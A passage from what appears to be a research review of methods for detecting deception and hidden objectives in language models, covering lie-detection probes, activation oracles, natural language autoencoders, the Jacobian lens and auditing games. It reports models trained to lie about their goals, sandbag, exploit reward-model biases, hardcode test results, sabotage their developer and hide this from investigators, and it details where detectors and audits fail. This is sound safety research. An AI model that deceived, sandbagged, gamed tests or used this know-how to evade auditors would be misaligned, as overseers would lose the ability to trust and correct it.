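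On the types of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any extra training. Detectors seemed to transfer between similar settings. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters also worked on sandbagging at chess, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised sandbagging. Combining datasets did not help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when given a prompt asking about the lie.

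So a more powerful detector can have the same problem as a linear probe. Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, the model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, it picks an option because a star marks it, then justifies the choice with facts about fish populations. The part of the computation that produces the justification may have no information about the star's influence. Second, some labelled lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with a confident user. Third, pressure may change what the model believes, in which case its contradictory answer is sincere.

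Some direct evidence supports the last two explanations, which concern the labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review each case with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. They still found the result difficult to trust.

### Falsehoods that the conversation exposes

More recent results are better. In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues published *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI. Their training set has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and nearly all of its labels can be assigned without knowing what the model believes. For example, if a tool returns one result and the model reports another, the conversation shows that the report is false. Many examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and come in versions with an honest and a dishonest reply, so a probe can't identify dishonesty from the word "yes"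 alone.

The researchers trained four types of probe, from sets of linear probes to a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens at once, and tested them on AI agents that carried out a secret side task while doing ordinary computer work. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of such tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Accuracy was still rising when the training data reached about 153,000 examples. This differs from what Hopkins and colleagues found when they combined datasets, perhaps because this training set is larger, is more varied and has cleaner labels.

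Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. Their transformer probe had to distinguish an organism's false denials of its own hidden goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the maths organism. Most of these scores are well above the median of 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported for both of their probes.

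However, a simpler method did about as well. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Although the organisms had learned to deny their goals, the follow-up question still detected lying in most of them. Like the earlier test, this one is limited to lies that a reader of the chain of thought had flagged.

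The exceptions are hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths organism may not believe, when questioned, that it underperforms on purpose. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the organism deliberately underperforming. Their own organism recommends a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal.

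They may be right, and the change from 0.63 to 0.93 supports them. But researchers could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any failure, because they can always reclassify a missed lie as a sincere statement. To rule that out, they need evidence of what the model believes from a source other than the detector.

### Verifying a belief is already lie detection

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this leaves researchers without examples they can label confidently. They are concerned mainly with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably not deceiving strategically, but acting more like an opossum that plays dead by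 instinct. Researchers can test whether a model's behavior is strategic by changing what its audience appears to know and seeing whether the model adapts.

Role-play also makes it uncertain which responses should be labelled as lies. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, describing how it snapped to attention. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may be like an actor, who isn't lying to the audience when he says false things on stage.

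A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. After the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. So its claim to be Qwen looks more like a sincere mistake than a lie. This undermines the usual way of labelling lies, in which researchers ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure and assume that the model's belief stayed the same.

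These problems have partial remedies. Researchers can try to detect any statement the model knows is false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They still have to establish what the model believes, and they miss deception by true statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models reliably mislead without saying anything false. Labels based on the chain of thought are fairly reliable for current models, but they cover only the lies that a model reasons about in writing. Researchers can also train a belief into a model, but they still have to check that the model holds it.

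The check is where the argument becomes circular. To show that a model organism is lying, researchers have to find out what it believes despite what it says, and that is lie detection. As Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, researchers can therefore build test sets only from lies that some method can already expose, at least in some setting. If v is the share of all lies that researchers can verify, and a detector catches a share t of those and a share u of the rest, it catches

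vt + (1 − v)u

of all lies. The tests measure only t. Suppose that t is 0.9 and that researchers can verify 40% of lies. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.36, if the detector misses all the others, to 0.96, if it catches them all. In practice nobody knows v either.

Evidence from several independent methods would make the problem less circular, because a lie that one method exposes can be used to test another. Smith and colleagues also suggest studying agents that act as well as talk. When a model that only converses contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement reflects its belief. If a coding agent edits a test so that its program passes and then reports that it fixed the program, the edit is evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent says. Even then, the false report could be a habit that training happened to reward.

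## Can activations be translated into plain language, and how is the translation tested?

To train a probe, researchers have to decide what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means. Some researchers therefore train language models to describe activations in words. A single model trained this way can answer many different questions and may mention something nobody had thought to look for, but its descriptions can be false even when they are fluent.

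### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It usually starts as a copy of that model. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Activation Oracles*, a question takes four steps:

1. The researcher runs the target model on some text and stores one or more activations.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
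3. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds each stored activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length: h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
4. The oracle writes its answer.

The training set has about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the target model's instructions, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The largest group consists of questions about which words came just before or after the stored activations, and these need no labelling.

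Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The Taboo models, for example, give hints about a word such as "moon" but never write it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task where the model follows a concealed instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often guesses, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

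Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on ordinary reasoning problems. A language model grader rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. More specific answers were often made up. When the target model was counting the ways to arrange some plates, the oracle's answer described the model as considering the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned fish in a pond.

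Even a correct answer may not show much, because the oracle has practised recovering nearby words and can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. To test for it, they placed identical phrases, such as "That means we only need to", in the model's reasoning about two versions of a problem, one complete and one missing a key fact, so that the nearby words stayed the same while the model's situation changed. In 53 of 54 cases the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact.

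The oracles also did poorly at detecting when a model had changed its answer to please the user, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute such results largely to a tendency to answer "No". On their own version of the task, the original oracle's answers were right only half the time, but comparing the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUROC of 0.83. That tendency doesn't obviously explain the earlier result, since Jakkli and colleagues had also reported it as an AUROC.

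Bauer and colleagues improved the training data by having a language model split a piece of written reasoning in two and ask questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the words of the first. This and other changes raised their benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They also recommend asking the same question several times. On a Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right. Filtering by agreement can't remove an error that the oracle makes every time. In Jakkli and colleagues' arithmetic test, for example, the oracle predicted "the number 10" for problems whose answers ranged from −8369 to 2408.

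### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need questions with known answers. It learns to write a description from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in May 2026, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the target model:

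- The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one word's vector in its prompt, and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement because no gradient passes through a choice of words. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, each description receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

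This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model reading a given text would be thinking about. During the reinforcement stage, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this style. They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

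FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many cases. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The initial training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could have developed a private code, with the reconstructor relying on odd word choices instead of meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the usable information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

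The descriptions often get details wrong. For a passage about Korean history, the Opus 4.6 NLA produced a description that named a historical source the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) independently tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave one language model only the description and had it choose the text's true continuation from ten options. They used another to compare each claim in the description with the source text.

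| Target model | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can do well on the first test and badly on the second if its theme is right but its details are wrong. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly included the fact that the passage gave someone's real name, but it had the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

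The last column measures unsupported claims, some of which could be true. A correct report of a plan that the model hadn't yet written down, for example, would count as unsupported. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved.

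### Why rebuilding the activation is not enough

A description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the second part could be deleted, or replaced by the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the reconstruction score. Changing the activation and observing how the model responds would distinguish these explanations, because they predict different behaviour.

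Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy and they tested only claims about the input text. Deleting a false claim on a related topic also did more harm than deleting a false claim on an unrelated topic. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if reconstruction depends on a description's closeness to the activation rather than its truth.

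The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of them. The remaining two point in opposite directions, so their average is zero and the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. In general, if every activation and every guess has length 1 and μ is the average activation given the description, the smallest possible expected error is

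2 − 2‖μ‖

so any information that leaves μ unchanged earns nothing. Lek and colleagues propose a version in which the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy leaves "right" and "up" equally plausible, "horizontal" settles the matter and earns a reward. On three models this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

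Independent evidence can help check an NLA's descriptions in ways the score doesn't. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. It's hard to think of a question for a probe or an oracle that would have led the researchers to those examples.

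Researchers can also edit a description and test whether the edit changes the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and edited related words too. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at the line break. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended with "mouse" or "house" instead. This shows that the added difference affects the rhyme, but it might simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

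A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference between the two versions made odd answers much more common, even though the edit didn't name a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the task's instructions would respond to steering in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

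### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the transcript Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never suggested in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

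To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one description did. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real use of Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

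Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. They steered the model with a vector derived from prompts that said it was being tested. Measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it in all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some differences were within the noise.

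These results are good evidence that the NLA detects something related to being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial wording or of a benchmark's format would also change in these ways. One control partly addresses this, because measured test awareness was low on real requests that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks, even though these superficially resemble safety tests. The objection matters for the claim that the model *believes* it is being tested, but may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the model represents tests differently from real use.

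The percentages themselves mean little, because they depend on the rule that one description is enough. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one description in 1,000 and its errors are independent. With 50 descriptions per transcript, it would wrongly flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of transcripts. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, the figure would be 39%. The method can also miss awareness that is there. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected it, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a remark didn't mention the suspicion. Sampling is hard to avoid, because the NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

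### The automated auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent investigate a model with a planted flaw. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training data included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

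The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. It sometimes did so using only the NLA and conversation with the target. In a typical success, it got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The NLA's training data didn't include the invented study, but its starting weights came from the target, which had been trained on it.

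The win rate was still only 12% to 15% (Dubach, 2026). The NLA gave no advantage when the investigator could search the one part of the training data that contained the study, because a search for "reward model" found the study almost immediately. The NLA also did not help the investigator find many more of the individual biases. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor who had tried only that layer would have missed the explanation.

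### What the descriptions add to the text

Most of the tests above involve information that a good reader could find in the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model represents but doesn't report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. The model saw either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. It did better with the descriptions for nearly every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either input, so an auditor with a stronger model may learn more by having it read the text.

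Another of their tests comes closer to examining why a model did something. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether Qwen's answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the error. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

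On two other tests, longer training made the descriptions less useful even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing reduced invented detail by adding a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised false ones. When they used this judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check claims only against the text, so this training doesn't directly correct false statements about the model's reasoning.

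An auditor may also want to reuse an NLA on a modified version of the model, since training a new NLA is expensive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that unchanged NLAs produced the secret word of twelve Taboo models at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave the NLA the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

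### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists words that an activation tends to make the target model say, immediately or later. The J-lens doesn't use a second language model, so it can't produce an invented explanation.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to a middle-layer activation, as if all layers used the same coordinates. The J-lens first converts the activation into the coordinates of the final layer. For one prompt, the Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each entry of the final vector changes when each entry of the middle-layer vector changes slightly. The researchers average these tables over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of positions t and t′, where t′ is the same as t or later:

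J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

They then multiply the activation by this average and apply the model's usual output steps:

word probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the usual rescaling, W_U gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts is meant to identify what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in a single prompt.

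When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens's list of words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether such words matter to the model's output, researchers can swap the activation's strengths along two words' directions and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, describes this kind of intervention on Claude's representation of Spanish. Claude then answered a question with "Victor Hugo", a French author, but still continued a Spanish passage in good Spanish. The lens therefore seems to find a representation that the model uses to answer questions about the language, but not the one it uses to write in it.

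Gurnee and colleagues also made a less obvious prediction. If a model reasons using representations of things it might say, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the related directions largely reversed the improvement.

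The basic lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists are mostly uninterpretable. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a refinement, the J++ lens. Because some positions contribute very noisy slopes, the method sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy ones. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. In their tests, the new lens identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The original lens may not suit every model. In an informal comparison on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better than the original lens at 33 of 34 layers.

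Even when the list of words is accurate, the reader has to infer how they are connected. During some safety tests, the J-lens returned "fake" and "fictional". Removing these representations sometimes exposed harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise not shown, which is evidence that they affected its behaviour. But "fake" could refer to the whole scenario or to a document within it, and the reader can't tell which from the list alone.

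## Can these methods find a hidden objective that researchers planted?

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret flaw and a second team, the investigators, tries to find it. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can check whether the investigators found it. The organisers also decide which tools the investigators may use. Black-box tools need only a model's input and output text, while white-box tools read or change its activations. Comparing results from the two kinds of tools can show whether looking inside the model helps investigators find the flaw.

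### The reward-model game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in 2025. Their model's secret objective was to exploit the 52 reward-model biases listed in the invented Oxford study from the previous section. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training, which they repeated in a modified form on Llama-3.3-70B:

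1. The model learned about the biases from synthetic documents, written as plain text instead of conversations.
2. It learned to exploit most of the biases, from example responses and by reinforcement learning.
3. The researchers trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

The objective included concealment. One of the 52 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to any response admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so a model optimizing for high scores should deny this possibility.

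The researchers kept five biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had never practised exploiting them. In the replication, training on the other biases made the model exploit these five more often too, which is evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. In the interpretability audit, investigators looked at which sparse autoencoder features were active on the token that introduces the assistant's reply. The autoencoder had been trained partly on the synthetic documents, so it was more likely than usual to learn a feature for reward-model biases.

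Investigators could also find the objective without looking inside the model, either by searching the training data, as described earlier, or by sampling the model's text. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant that was behaving strangely, 11.4% did. Even 1.2% is useful, because an investigator can draw hundreds of samples. The game showed that sparse autoencoders can help find a planted objective, but not that investigators needed them.

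In the replication, both of these sampling methods failed almost completely after the third stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. One of its features connected habits that look unrelated from outside: it was active when the model with the planted objective recommended a film, wrote a number with needless decimal places or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that describe the biases. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew the objective when they picked the feature out, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

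A person who has learned the answer can't play again, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck with an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were important for winning. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may somewhat overstate the agents' ability.

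### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box tools on six models with simpler secrets. Three were the Taboo models from the previous section. Of the others, one assumes the user is a woman, another that the user is a man, and the third follows an encoded instruction that it won't reveal. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received an exchange with the model being tested and the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret.

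Prefilling worked best. The auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. Prefilling and having the model write the user's message both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender models and the encoded instruction. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also beat the baseline in those cases, but by less. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models when the auditor asked about the secret directly.

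Cywiński and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the weaker white-box results. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at all. White-box tools did better on ordinary prompts, where the model has to use what it knows to answer.

In an earlier draft of the same study, white-box tools looked much stronger on the Taboo models. The researchers had trained those models without any unrelated conversations, which pushed their activations towards the secret in a way that ordinary training would not. To remove this unrealistic advantage, they retrained the Taboo and gender models with ten unrelated examples for every secret-related one.

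### AuditBench

The AuditBench study is much larger. Each of its 56 models is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to act as a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is inventing citations about AI safety, and another is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, two models were trained on 40,000 documents about made-up tests of the assistant, and two on 3,000 sample conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

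Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to confess. The milder method trained them on the original answers rewritten with the confession removed, and the stronger one also penalised the original answers. Without this training, the models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the others on about 9%. After the stronger training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

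The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the model being tested in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was correct. The table gives average success rates over all 56 models, with 16 runs on each.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
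| Prefilling, writing the user's message, or completing plain text | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Completing plain text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

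The helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results at once.

White-box tools helped on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. Without steering towards honesty, the other four averaged about 51%. Completing plain text with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. After the stronger concealment training, the white-box tools did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either type improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

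The 86.6% probably depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw will tend to produce similar documents when someone gives it plain text to continue. That is useful if a real flaw also comes from documents describing it, but most real flaws presumably don't.

AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the score doesn't penalise an agent for making nine wrong guesses.

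Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported a slightly higher success rate, 59%, in *Introspection Adapters*, by training models to describe their own behaviour. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes each copy describe its own planted behaviour. The same weights also work on copies with other behaviours. In their comparison, the next-best tool scored 53% and the best white-box tool 44%. Against the 58.0% in the table, the lead over black-box tools is only about one percentage point.

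### Why a useful signal may not lead to the answer

White-box tools sometimes helped the agent find the hidden behaviour more often. One AuditBench model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The agent used the autoencoder's features for AI governance to work out what to ask about. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper model.

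In other cases the tool returned relevant evidence but the agent didn't use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model, for example, cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a feature fits a known behaviour is much easier than inferring the behaviour from a list of features. A researcher who knows what was planted can therefore easily overrate a clue, including in the studies covered in earlier sections.

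Agents also never tried plain-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, which is partly why a helper model improved results so much. Some tools were distracting. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to flaws they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on those. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them.

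Some of this gap may close as agents improve, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025. But a stronger agent would also learn more from conversation, so it isn't clear that white-box tools would gain the most.

### Innocent models and open saboteurs

An auditing game can measure false alarms only if some of its models have no hidden problem. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave investigators five models and asked which were deliberately underperforming on tests. Two were, and the other three were not. The team that made the models could also add harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives.

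The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two guilty models and accusing all three innocent ones. The black-box methods did badly because the guilty models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. The probes did better, correctly flagging one guilty model on many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the investigators didn't know which readings to trust.

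The investigators then had 80 more hours, in which they were allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both models with a planted objective, but it sometimes improved the other models too. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues later found that sparse autoencoders and other probes showed some promise, but by then they knew which models had the planted objective.

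The investigator did much better in a later game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, using records of real work inside the company. A human auditor using an entirely black-box method reviewed about 2,100 automatically generated test conversations per model and distinguished all three saboteurs from two harmless versions within two hours.

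These saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Even so, the automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of them. The auditor had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

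### What finding a planted objective shows

The usual objection to these games is that planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models were trained briefly and narrowly on one behaviour, which changes a small and readable part of what a model represents. A flaw that developed gradually alongside everything else might be more spread out. This can matter a lot, since the white-box results for the first version of the Taboo models depended on an accident of the training data.

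Shenoy and colleagues tested one part of this objection. Their method normally starts from a clean model and detects what later training added, but nobody has a clean copy of a model whose flaw was there from the start. So they put each of two AuditBench behaviours into the starting model before training the adapter. The method still worked, but much less well, with the models describing the behaviour in 8% and 10% of responses, down from 22% and 26% in the usual order.

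Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that chose to underperform for some purpose might reveal this in its chain of thought, though it might also notice the investigation and adapt. Some planted behaviours also rarely appear, so an investigator who misses one hasn't necessarily failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set minimum standards in advance for how often a model must show its behaviour when prompted to, and only 7 of 13 AuditBench models met them.

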